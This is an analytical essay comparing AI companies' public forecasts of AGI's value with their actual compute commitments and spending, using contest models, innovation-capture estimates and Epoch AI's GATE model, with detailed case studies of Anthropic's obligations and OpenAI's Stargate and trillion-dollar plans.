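# Do AI companies spend as if they believed their own forecasts of AGI's value?

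## Which statements and which money are being compared?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Companies define it differently, but several are trying to build it, and their leaders have put its value in the trillions of dollars. The same companies raise capital, sign contracts and build data centers, and much of this financing and spending is on public record. People disagree about whether it is consistent with the leaders' statements about AGI's value.

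Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looks timid or reckless depending on which spending figure is used. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he found it hard to see how there would not be trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030. He also said that Anthropic could not buy $1 trillion a year of computing capacity for 2027, because it would go bankrupt if growth came a year late. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) compares this position with the 2026 building plans of Amazon ($200 billion), Alphabet (up to $185 billion) and Meta (up to $135 billion). *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by November Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, of which only $70.7 billion was due within twelve months.

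Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI models, whether bought or rented. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable models. Hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, build very large data centers and rent them out, and some of them also train frontier models. A hyperscaler's spending appears mainly as capital expenditure (capex) on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment, while a lab's appears mainly as commitments to rent compute. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) describes a ledger of signed compute contracts in which OpenAI is the buyer for $730.4 billion, Anthropic for $671.5 billion, and Microsoft, the third largest, for $70.9 billion.

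### Value to the world, revenue and cost

A forecast of AI's value to the world includes everyone's gains. When Patel told Amodei that human wages total about $50 trillion a year, he was describing the amount of work AI might do, and no company would collect all of that. Amodei made a similar point about AI that cures diseases. Patients would gain far more than they paid, and drug companies and AI companies would split the rest in some unknown proportion. An AI company's capturable payoff is the part it could keep as profit. Its stated payoff is the gain that the company or its leader publicly announces, with a date, and it can be many times larger.

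Forecasts of a company's own revenue come closer to what it could keep, although it must still cover its costs, and companies measure revenue differently. Fast-growing firms often quote a run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors its run rate was approaching $50 billion, well below the figure of about $70 billion that had been circulating. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners and OpenAI does not, so investors had scaled up OpenAI's number to compare the two companies.

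Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly sought up to $7 trillion for an AI chip project. *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024) put that at 13 times the world's chip sales for 2023. The figure is a proposed cost, though it is easy to misremember as an estimate of what AGI is worth. A spending plan is only indirect evidence about the payoff. Someone who invests $7 trillion of their own money must expect more than that back, but Altman was asking other people for the money.

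Gross spending also differs from the amount a company needs beyond its income. OpenAI gave investors a compute spending figure of about $600 billion in February 2026 and $856 billion in July, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Yet projected cash burn, the amount by which outgoings exceed income, fell to $278 billion in the July presentation, presumably because OpenAI had raised its revenue forecast by more than its cost forecast.

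### From remark to cash

All kinds of figures are reported as money that a company "will spend". The amount the company would lose by backing out is a better guide to how strong each figure is as evidence.

| Stage | What it is | What it costs to abandon |
|---|---|---|
| Remark | A leader's statement in an interview or a post | A little credibility |
| Announced plan | A published sum, usually with a date | Embarrassment, and perhaps a fall in the share price |
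| Letter of intent | A signed outline of terms the parties hope to agree | Usually no payment; some strain on the relationship |
| Conditional investment | Money promised if something happens first, such as a data center opening | Nothing if the condition fails; a legal claim if it is met and the investor refuses |
| Cancellable contract | A binding purchase with a way out | A notice period, a fee or a lost deposit |
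| Non-cancellable obligation | A payment due whether or not the buyer uses the capacity | The whole remaining sum, unless the supplier defaults or the buyer goes bankrupt |
| Cash spent | Chips, buildings and rent already paid for | The money itself, less any resale value |

Committed capital means cash a company has already spent plus whatever it is legally bound to pay. It excludes announced plans and letters of intent. A purchase obligation, which is a contract to buy goods or capacity in the future, counts to the extent that the buyer cannot get out of it.

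Money can move down this table quickly, from announced plans to signed contracts. In March 2025, Stargate, a $500 billion data center project involving OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, was only an announced plan. Oracle then had $130 billion in signed contracts it had yet to fulfill, known in accounting as remaining performance obligations, and Fortune (2025) noted that none of it came from Stargate. OpenAI has since signed a Stargate contract with Oracle worth about $300 billion.

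Other announced investments stall before they become binding. In September 2025 the chipmaker NVIDIA (2025) announced a letter of intent under which it "intends to invest up to $100 billion" in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI brought each gigawatt of data centers into use. The letter did not commit Nvidia to invest. Ten weeks later its finance chief, Colette Kress, told an investor conference that the two companies still had no definitive agreement (Fortune, 2025). Yang and Li, in *Nvidia CFO*, report that Nvidia warned in its quarterly risk disclosures that there might never be one. In February 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that the investment "was never a commitment" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says*, 2026).

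A signed contract does not always commit a company to spend the full amount. AIStockWire lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. Those terms are known because Anthropic had to publish them before selling shares to the public. OpenAI has made no such filing, and no public document shows whether it can cancel $688 billion of its contracts. Even the term "non-cancelable" has limits, since Anthropic may leave its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it.

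Suppliers' figures can be even less firm. SB Energy, a SoftBank developer building data centers for OpenAI, reported a backlog of about $439 billion and expected to book roughly $1 billion of it as revenue within 24 months. Cape Fear Advisors found that SB Energy describes the backlog as "a hypothetical estimate" in its share-sale documents.

Anthropic has spent far less cash than it has committed to spend. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, put the company's compute and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026 at 55 percent of its $16.3 billion revenue, or about $9 billion. The figures in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, add up to about $12 billion, including $9.7 billion for research on future models. Either total is little more than a hundredth of the obligations the company disclosed that November.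 Anthropic also raised a record $81.3 billion in cash from its share sale that month, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

### Rules for a fair comparison

An annual revenue forecast is comparable to a year's obligations, not to a total that runs to 2045. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its obligations before the end of 2030, or a little over $100 billion a year.

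The forecast and the spending must also belong to the same party. Amodei did not say whose revenue would reach the trillions, and much of the surrounding conversation was about the industry as a whole. If he meant all AI companies together, that revenue should be compared with the whole industry's spending on compute, and Anthropic's spending only with its expected share of the revenue. The industry's spending is much larger than Anthropic's. He roughly estimated that the industry would be spending multiple trillions a year on compute by 2028 or 2029, but declined to give exact numbers for Anthropic.

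Forecasts also need to be weighted by probability. Leaders tend to quote the outcome they think most likely or most exciting, but minimum payments are due in every outcome. If a company sees a 50 percent chance of $1 trillion in yearly revenue and a 50 percent chance of $200 billion, its probability-weighted forecast is $600 billion. Comparing its costs with $1 trillion makes it look more hesitant than it is. Amodei has given probabilities for his own timing. He put about 50 percent on his "country of geniuses in a data center" arriving within one to three years, and at least 95 percent on it arriving within ten. Contract payments that depend on conditions need the same weighting, because some of that money will never be due.

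Finally, totals depend on what counts as a commitment. Reports on Anthropic's stock market listing gave figures ranging from $276.2 billion to as much as $750 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) counted only the $276.2 billion minimum that the company must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses their capacity. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (KSL, 2026), a Reuters story, gave at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. Two Fortune articles published on the same day also gave different totals. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) used the figure in its title, while Kahn (2026) gave at least $475 billion for cloud services, rising to as much as $750 billion with leases on chips.

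A week later, Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) gave a total of $895.4 billion, which included leases on facilities not yet operating. Of this, $213.8 billion came with termination rights or depended on conditions, such as a supplier obtaining financing or permits. Anthropic had excluded another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments because those contracts set no fixed amount. Including them brings the total above $1 trillion. Over about two months, figures for the company's commitments therefore ranged from $276 billion to more than $1 trillion without any of them being a mistake.

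### One data center, four totals

Adding up figures from different companies creates a worse problem, because the same money can be counted several times. Suppose a lab agrees to rent a new data center for five years at a total of $50 billion. The lab reports a $50 billion commitment. The cloud company adds $50 billion to its order backlog, then spends perhaps $35 billion on construction and equipment, which it reports as capex. Of that, $25 billion might go to a chipmaker, which reports it as revenue. Adding all four figures gives $160 billion of AI investment, although the lab has promised only $50 billion and the data center cost $35 billion.

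Oracle is at the center of a real chain of this kind. DIGITIMES's *Oracle's AI cloud deal with OpenAI drives surge in obligations* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's five-year, $300 billion contract made up most of the recent rise in Oracle's obligations. CIO Dive reported that Oracle planned to invest $35 billion in a year, mostly in data center equipment, when its backlog was $455 billion. Some of the equipment spending goes to chipmakers, and NVIDIA's revenue from all its customers was $96.2 billion in one quarter of 2026. The sums differ at each link because contracts are signed years before construction and each supplier has other customers, but they overlap heavily.

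Leases add another payment to the chain, because a tenant often resells leased space as cloud computing. AIStockWire therefore lists $201 billion of data center leases in a separate table. Invested money can also return to the investor. If Nvidia had invested its $100 billion in OpenAI, part of it would probably have come back as payment for chips. Similarly, Zinner found that some of the companies Anthropic pays for compute are also its shareholders and lenders.

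A comparison should use spending from only one link in the chain. The labs' contracts measure what they have promised to spend, while capex measures what the builders have invested in a given year, so the two should not be added together.

### What spending can reveal about an AI race

This accounting also matters for safety. Formal models of AI races generally assume that each competitor places a high value on winning, and in some, competitors therefore cut corners on safety to get there first. Outsiders cannot observe how highly a company values winning, and executives have reasons to exaggerate it to investors and perhaps to play it down to regulators. Spending is one of the few visible signs of what they believe, but it is an imperfect one, partly because it also depends on what rivals spend. When Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of compute would bring substantially more than $300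 billion, Patel replied that it would if a competitor were buying a trillion. A company might match a rival's spending for fear of falling behind, even if it doubts that winning is worth that much.

If a company's spending, carefully counted, is still much less than its leader's forecasts seem to justify, the forecasts may be inflated, since large numbers attract money, staff and attention. The company may instead believe its forecasts but be unable to finance or build more, because investors and lenders have limits and so do the supplies of chips and electricity. Its leaders may also privately think the payoff is more distant or less certain than they say in public. More than one of these explanations can be true, and the mix may differ between companies.

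## How much should a company spend if it believes its forecast?

A company that expects AGI to be worth trillions of dollars should spend heavily to build it, but less than the full payoff, because spending that much would leave no profit. How much it should spend depends partly on the payoff and partly on what rivals do. Economists have a standard model of this problem, which gives a rough benchmark for the companies' actual spending.

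### A contest for one prize

In a Tullock contest, several competitors spend money to win a prize. Each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, and the losers do not get their money back. The economist Gordon Tullock used the model to study lobbying for government favors. Corchón's *The theory of contests* surveys the model's properties and applications, and Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe showed in 2003 that some innovation contests and patent races have the same structure.

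Suppose n equal companies compete for a prize worth V. If one company spends x and its rivals together spend Y, its expected profit is Vx/(x + Y) − x. One more dollar of spending raises its expected winnings by VY/(x + Y)² dollars, and the company should keep spending until that gain falls to exactly one dollar. Equal companies all settle on the same x, so Y is (n − 1)x and total spending is nx. Substituting these into the condition gives:

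- spending per company: V(n − 1)/n²
- total spending: V(n − 1)/n

If four companies compete for $10 trillion, each spends about $1.9 trillion and the total is $7.5 trillion. If one company spent only $1 trillion while the others spent $1.9 trillion each, another $100 billion would raise its expected winnings by about $126 billion, so it would gain by spending more. At $1.9 trillion, another $100 billion would raise its expected winnings by slightly less than $100 billion, so it stops there. Its one-in-four chance of winning is worth $2.5 trillion, which leaves an expected profit of about $600 billion.

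With more rivals, total spending rises but each company spends less. Two companies would together spend half the value of the prize, or a quarter each. Ten would together spend 90 percent of it, or 9 percent each.

Companies may also disagree about how much the prize is worth. Suppose there are only two companies, the first values the prize at $10 trillion and the second at $2 trillion, and each knows the other's valuation. By the same reasoning, the first spends about $1.4 trillion and the second about $0.3 trillion. If both valued it at $10 trillion, each would spend $2.5 trillion. A company can therefore believe its forecast completely and still spend much less than the forecast seems to justify, because its rivals don't believe it.

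### Chance and delay

So far the prize has been certain and immediate. Suppose instead that the $10 trillion prize has only a 20 percent chance of existing and is five years away. A 20 percent chance of $10 trillion is worth $2 trillion on average. Because investors could earn a return elsewhere in the meantime, at a discount rate of 15 percent a year, money that arrives in five years is worth about half as much as money today (1.15⁵ is about 2.01). The prize is then worth about $1 trillion today, and the four companies should spend about $0.75 trillion in total, or $186 billion each. That is a tenth of what they would spend on a certain and immediate prize.

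Very different beliefs lead to almost the same total:

| Prize | Chance that it exists | Years away | Value today | Total spending by four companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 20% | 5 | $0.99 trillion | $0.75 trillion |
| $2 trillion | 100% | 5 | $0.99 trillion | $0.75 trillion |
| $100 trillion | 2% | 5 | $0.99 trillion | $0.75 trillion |
| $10 trillion | 40% | 10 | $0.99 trillion | $0.74 trillion |
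| $10 trillion | 80% | 15 | $0.98 trillion | $0.74 trillion |

An outsider who sees only the $0.75 trillion cannot tell whether the companies are sure of a modest payoff or are betting on a small chance of an enormous one. The outsider also cannot tell whether they expect a likely payoff in 15 years or an unlikely one in five years.

The total also depends on the discount rate. At 5 percent, the total in the first row would be about $1.2 trillion. Investors in risky ventures often demand a high rate partly to make up for the ventures that fail, so using such a rate after multiplying by a 20 percent chance of success would count the risk of failure twice.

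These totals are the value today of everything the companies spend during the contest, not annual budgets. They also cover only spending aimed at winning the prize. They exclude a data center that pays for itself by serving today's customers, because a company could justify building it without believing in AGI.

### How much of the value the winner keeps

V in these formulas is the payoff a company can capture, which may be a small part of what AGI is worth to the world. The economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the value of past innovations went to the innovators. According to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of his paper, innovators in US business outside farming have kept about 2.2 percent of the total gains since the Second World War. Their share was about 7 percent at first and shrank over time. Nordhaus concluded in the paper that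 most of the benefits went to consumers. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, added estimates for major industries and reached the same conclusion.

Nordhaus also considered what could have justified the rise in technology shares between 1995 and 2000. In his example, productivity growth in the "new economy" jumps from 5 to 15 percent a year. If entrepreneurs could keep 90 percent of the resulting gains, the value of their companies would rise by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise in the stock market. If they kept 2.2 percent, the value would rise by only about $150 billion, so investors could have been right about the technology and still have paid far too much for the shares.

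AI developers could make large profits even if they kept only a small share of the value AI creates. If AI created as much value as the world pays in wages, about $50 trillion a year, and its developers kept 2.2 percent of it, they would make about $1.1 trillion a year. At a 15 percent discount rate, a permanent profit of that size is worth $7.3 trillion when it begins.

The total gain might also be far smaller. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* discusses a paper by the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is only about 4 percent higher by 2040, because the tasks that are hardest to automate hold back everything else. Four percent of world output is about $4.4 trillion a year, and 2.2 percent of that is about $100 billion a year, which makes the prize roughly $650 billion. Forecasts vary even more than this. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar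 Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found published estimates of AI's addition to annual growth over the next decade ranging from 0.1 to 30 percent.

Nordhaus's figure is an average over all kinds of innovation, and AI companies could keep a larger or smaller share. A company with a long lead could charge high prices for years if computing capacity were scarce. If rivals or free models caught up within months, customers would get nearly all the gain.

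### Diminishing returns and the value of being first

In the basic contest, a company that spends twice as much as a rival is twice as likely to win. Spending more on compute may improve a company's chances by less than that. Economists allow for this by raising each company's spending to a power before calculating its chance of winning. With an exponent of one half, a company must spend four times as much as a rival to be twice as likely to win. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives the expected profits in such contests, which imply that each company spends what it would in the basic contest, multiplied by the exponent. An exponent of one half therefore cuts the $0.75 trillion total to about $0.37 trillion.

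*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing AI labs and assumes that quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles the pace of progress. If a lab's chance of winning were proportional to its pace, that chance would rise with the square root of its research compute, an exponent of one half. But nobody has measured the exponent for the race to AGI.

An exponent above one describes a contest closer to a winner-take-all race, in which a small advantage in spending gives a large advantage in the odds of winning. With four companies, total spending reaches the full value of the prize at an exponent of 4/3, leaving no expected profit. *From Monopoly to Competition* shows that at an exponent of two or more, expected profit is zero however many competitors there are. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game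 when R > 2*, found that above two there is an equilibrium in which competitors choose their spending at random. Total spending could sometimes exceed the value of the prize, but a company would not accept a loss on average, because it could stay out and lose nothing.

AI that speeds up AI research could raise the exponent, because a company slightly ahead would have better tools for extending its lead. Gan's model covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. By the end of that period, the same compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the start. The labs take about 15 months to make the first half of the progress and three months to make the second. A lead of a few weeks could therefore become very large, even if each extra chip adds less than the one before.

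In Gan's model, each lab races harder as the number of labs grows, whereas in the basic Tullock contest each company spends less. Labs choose what share of their compute to put into research, and faster progress raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every lab's stake. Each lab counts only its own part of the added loss, and that part is smaller when there are more labs. If every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and the reason to race would disappear.

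Fear of losing to a rival can even make a company invest at an expected loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats AGI as an investment companies can make now or put off. Waiting is normally valuable when the outcome is uncertain, but much less so if a rival may take the whole prize in the meantime. At some combinations of prize size and risk, which the paper calls the "suicide region", companies invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose money. This can happen because staying out does not protect them from a catastrophe caused by a rival. Sharing the prize among the competitors removes this incentive.

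Rising costs also complicate the benchmark. In the basic contest, companies spend the same fraction of the prize whether it is large or small. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) shows that the fraction grows with the prize when each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, as it might when everyone wants the same chips. The paper studies contests with many entrants, so its exact results do not carry over to four companies, but a chip shortage could increase spending while limiting what the money buys.

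### GATE: how much the whole economy should invest

All of these contests take the size of the prize as given. The research group Epoch AI built a model in which the gains come from automating work, and used it to calculate how much the world should invest in AI. *GATE* (2025), the paper describing the model, sets out a loop with three parts:

1. Investment pays for chips and for research into better hardware and algorithms. Together these determine "effective compute", which is computing capacity adjusted for improvements in software.
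2. Training on more effective compute lets AI do a larger fraction of the tasks in the economy. Compute used to run the trained systems determines how many "digital workers" there are to do them.
3. Digital workers, human workers and ordinary capital produce output. People consume part of it, and the rest goes into ordinary capital and more AI.

An imaginary social planner decides how much to invest, aiming to make a typical household's consumption as valuable as possible over time. In the default version, the planner knows that AI will eventually be able to do every task.

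In Potlogea and Ho's model (*AI and explosive growth redux*, 2025), the planner's best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. The model starts from actual compute spending of about $200 billion a year, less than a hundredth as much. Investment has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected hyperscaler capital spending of $770 billion for 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027, but the 2026 figure is about 3 percent of what the planner would have spent in 2025.

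Potlogea and Ho attribute the result mainly to the $50 trillion the world pays in wages each year. If AI could do all that work, having such AI a year sooner would be worth tens of trillions of dollars, so very large investments could pay off even if they produced little at first. Several things limit the planner's investment. Output that goes into AI cannot go into ordinary capital or to households, which prefer to consume sooner. Research has diminishing returns, and expanding the chip supply too quickly becomes very expensive.

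Epoch AI says the most important assumptions are the compute needed to automate all tasks, how early partial automation begins, and the returns to spending on hardware and software research. The compute requirement is extremely uncertain. The model's default is about 10^36.5 computing operations, some 60 billion times the largest training run in its starting data, but Epoch AI considers anything from 10^33 to 10^41 plausible.

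The planner's investment stays large under some more realistic assumptions. One option lowers the apparent payoff from research to reflect that companies cannot keep all the benefits of their discoveries. Even when this makes research spending look a tenth as effective, the planner's initial investment hardly changes. Potlogea and Ho then added a 50 percent chance that AI could never automate more than 30 percent of tasks, and investment fell to about 15 percent of world output, or more than $16 trillion a year.

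The research option has a much smaller effect than applying Nordhaus's finding to AI as a whole would. It reduces the apparent return on research into chips and algorithms, but the planner still counts everything the finished chips produce. A company buying those chips would have to share the gains with its customers. The $25 trillion is therefore an estimate of the spending that would be good for everyone if the model were right, and it would be a mistake to expect companies to spend that much out of self-interest.

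### Criticism of GATE

The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, praised its treatment of hardware and software but noted that the planner's choice does not predict what markets will do. Companies ignore some benefits to others, which leads them to invest too little. They also ignore some harms, and in markets where the winner takes nearly everything, they may invest too much to secure a monopoly. Golub also objected that the model fixes how well AI and human work complement each other, although this is likely to change as AI improves.

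The economists Andrey Fradkin and Seth Benzell were harsher in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. They put the chance of the model's default forecast for 2027, 23 percent growth in the world economy, at about one in a thousand. They called the model's link between compute and automation arbitrary. That link covers physical jobs such as mining without separately accounting for the robots needed to do them. Even at the online version's most pessimistic settings, Benzell got a forecast of 10 percent growth in 2030.

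Benzell also pointed out that competing labs train similar models several times over, which the planner would not do, and suggested dividing the training figures by five to allow for this. Fradkin replied that companies also underinvest because they cannot keep the gains, and guessed that this effect was larger. If so, companies that believe in AGI should spend much less than the planner would, despite the race.

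Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticized the model from the opposite side. He argued that its assumptions effectively exclude AI that works faster or better than any human, and said even its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median forecast.

When Epoch AI launched GATE, it called the default result unrealistic and recommended using the model for general patterns instead of exact figures. Potlogea and Ho could not say why actual investment was so much lower, but they suggested possible reasons, including expected regulation and taxes, the cost of robots, and conformism. They also accepted that investors might see flaws in the model that its builders had missed. Even so, they took the result as some evidence that the world was investing too little. The evidence is weak, because the same gap would appear if the model were wrong. Epoch AI's documentation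 still lists a full sensitivity analysis as future work, and no revised version of the model seems to have appeared.

### What would count as inconsistent

Almost any level of spending fits some set of beliefs, but leaders' public forecasts narrow the range. For example, Amodei's odds on a "country of geniuses in a data center" roughly amount to a 50 percent chance that it arrives in two years and a 45 percent chance that it arrives in six and a half. If profits began as soon as it arrived, a $10 trillion prize would be worth about $5.6 trillion today at a 15 percent discount rate. One of four equal companies should then spend about $1 trillion in total trying to win it. With a diffusion lag of three years between the AI becoming able to do the work and the revenue arriving, the figure would fall to about $0.7 trillion.

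The calculation also works in reverse. If a company gave those odds but planned to spend $20 billion on the whole contest, its spending would be consistent with a prize of about $190 billion, assuming no lag. A prize that small would be very hard to reconcile with a public forecast of trillions in yearly revenue, unless the company expected to keep almost none of it. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), an NBER working paper, applies similar reverse reasoning to the whole industry.

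A company might spend less than the benchmark even if it believes its forecast. The benchmark assumes that the company can raise the money and buy the chips, and it leaves out ruin risk, the chance that fixed payments bankrupt the company even if its long-run forecast is right.

Spending can also be too high to fit a forecast. If the bottlenecks in Jones and Tonetti's paper held and companies captured only Nordhaus's 2.2 percent of AGI's value, their share would be worth about $320 billion today, even if AGI were certain to arrive in five years. Companies that together spent more than that would expect to lose money. Spending is inconsistent with a forecast when no plausible combination of AGI's value, its probability, its arrival date and the share companies capture fits the amount spent.

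## What became of OpenAI's trillion-dollar plans?

The highest and lowest figures for OpenAI's spending are both poor measures of what the company has staked. In 2024 Altman reportedly wanted up to $7 trillion for a chip project, and in the first quarter of 2026 OpenAI's capital expenditure was $46 million. In the Tullock contest, one of four equal companies competing for a certain and immediate $10 trillion prize should spend about $1.9 trillion. By that benchmark, $7 trillion is far too much even for a firm believer in AGI, while $46 million suggests almost no belief at all. In 2025 and 2026 OpenAI also gave figures of $500 billion, $1.4 trillion, $600 billion and $856 billion, and it is much more firmly committed to some of these than to others.

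### Seven trillion dollars for chips

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024, citing unnamed sources, that Altman was discussing the chip project with investors including the government of the United Arab Emirates. Sam Lessin, a Silicon Valley investor, called it "showmanship", according to Daniel. Altman answered his critics on X without disputing the number.

A month later, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, Altman denied ever saying that OpenAI was raising $7 trillion and called the story misinformation. But he still defended the idea behind it. He argued that people buy one phone each however cheap phones get, but will use far more compute if its price falls, so the world should invest heavily in making more. This argument is about what the world will need and doesn't commit OpenAI to anything.

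In *Behind OpenAI’s audacious Pplan to make AI flow like electricity* (2024), a New York Times investigation that appeared in the Oman Observer, two people briefed on the conversation said Altman had told executives at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, that his vision would take $7 trillion and many years. It included 36 chip plants and additional data centers. A plant can cost as much as $43 billion, so 36 would cost at most about $1.5 trillion, and the data centers must have accounted for much of the rest. TSMC's executives reportedly found the idea absurd. Even a few extra plants would have been a very risky investment for them.

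OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Times that the company had never considered multitrillion-dollar projects. She said the world's AI infrastructure could cost trillions over several decades, while OpenAI was exploring hundreds of billions. The accounts are partly compatible, since Altman could have been describing the worldwide total. But he was also asking investors and chipmakers to help pay for it, so the denial is hard to accept in full if the Times's sources were right.

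There is no sign that anyone put money into the 36 plants. The $7 trillion was a private pitch that never became an announced plan. When the Times published its account, OpenAI was trying to raise $6.5 billion for its own business, less than a thousandth as much. By then, Altman had moved on to a smaller proposal, which he presented at the White House, for data centers that would each cost $100 billion, hold 2 million chips and use 5 gigawatts of power.

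### Stargate: $500 billion announced, about $31 billion running

The first large figure that OpenAI itself published was for Stargate. *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years in American data centers for OpenAI and would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Emirati technology investment firm, were to provide the equity. SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility. The announcement did not give each partner's share, and the partners were still finalizing their agreements.

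Introl (2025), a data center services company, later reported on its blog that SoftBank and OpenAI had each contributed $19 billion for a 40 percent stake in the venture. Even if that is right, their combined $38 billion is less than 8 percent of the $500 billion.

The $100 billion that Stargate was supposed to invest immediately did not appear. By mid-2025, according to Heise's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*, the joint venture had reportedly signed no contracts, and Oracle and OpenAI were building without SoftBank. Their site was in Abilene, Texas, where builders had started clearing land in May 2024, eight months before Stargate was announced.

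OpenAI's plans grew much faster than construction did. In July 2025 Oracle and OpenAI agreed to add 4.5 gigawatts, bringing the capacity "under development" above 5 gigawatts (RCR Wireless, *Oracle, OpenAI add 4.5 GW of Stargate AI capacity*). In September the partners named five more sites and promised to reach their full target of 10 gigawatts and $500 billion by the end of the year, ahead of schedule (Fortune, 2025). They must have meant sites and agreements, because only one building was running at the time.

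Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* tracks the site with satellite images, permits and company statements:

| Date | Buildings running | Power for computing equipment | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 megawatts | $3.9 billion |
| December 2025 | 2 | 206 megawatts | $7.8 billion |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 megawatts | $15.6 billion |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 megawatts | $23.4 billion |
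| November 2026 | 8 | 824 megawatts | $31.2 billion |

Oracle confirmed the 618-megawatt figure on an earnings call. The November row is an estimate. The May row may be a few weeks early, since Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026) reported that the third and fourth buildings, due to be finished in March according to their permits, were still not online in June. Cleanview also cited a report that power and cooling faults had taken the site offline for days at a time during its first winter.

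Only one of seven American Stargate sites, Abilene, was operating when Epoch AI surveyed them in April 2026. The seven sites had more than 9 gigawatts planned, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). At the Ohio site, builders had cleared some land but had not visibly started on a large data center. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* shows that a Texas site with a projected cost of $32.5 billion had no computing power online in July. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, expects OpenAI to have about 2.2 gigawatts running worldwide by the end of 2027.

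Twenty-two months into a 48-month plan, the only running site had cost about 6 percent of the announced sum. More money has gone into unfinished sites, but no total is public. Construction spending tends to come late in such projects. Epoch AI judged in April that the partners could still finish by 2029 if they found the financing and equipment and overcame local opposition.

The $500 billion figure may be too high for the 9 gigawatts planned. Abilene's cost works out at $26 billion per gigawatt, based on the roughly 1.2 gigawatts it needs with cooling included. At that rate, 9 gigawatts would cost about $235 billion, less than half the $500 billion. The gap may exist because newer chips cost more per gigawatt or because the $500 billion includes operating costs.

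In practice, Stargate has become a name for data centers that other companies build and equip for OpenAI. The developer Crusoe built the Abilene site, and OpenAI did not pay for the construction. Oracle owns the chips there and supplies the computing capacity to OpenAI. At the Milam County and Ohio sites, SoftBank is to own the hardware.

OpenAI can also still change plans it has not signed contracts for. It had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, but in March 2026 it dropped the expansion and said it would put the capacity elsewhere. Crusoe found another tenant for the adjoining 900 megawatts, OpenAI's rival Microsoft, so abandoning such a large plan apparently cost OpenAI little.

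### The $1.4 trillion in commitments

In August 2025, Altman told reporters at a dinner to expect OpenAI to spend "trillions of dollars" on data centers (Fortune, 2025). That autumn, the investor Brad Gerstner asked him on a podcast about the company's reported revenue of $13 billion, a small fraction of the $1.4 trillion it had committed to computing infrastructure. Altman replied that revenue was well above that and offered to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares (Fortune, 2025).

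A few days later, Altman himself wrote on X of "commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next 8 years" (quoted in Bort, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI has $20B ARR*). He expected the revenue run rate to pass $20 billion by the end of the year and reach hundreds of billions by 2030. OpenAI's revenue for the whole of 2025 did turn out to be $13 billion, so his answer to Gerstner was right only if he meant the run rate.

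The venture capitalist Tunguz broke down $1.15 trillion of the deals by supplier. The last column shows the kind of agreement behind each sum as of late 2025.

| Supplier | Amount | Kind of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $350 billion | Term sheet for custom chips |
| Oracle | $300 billion | Signed contract |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Signed commitment to buy cloud services |
| Nvidia | $100 billion | Letter of intent |
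| AMD | $90 billion | Signed supply agreement, delivered in stages |
| Amazon | $38 billion | Signed seven-year contract |
| CoreWeave | $22 billion | Signed contracts |

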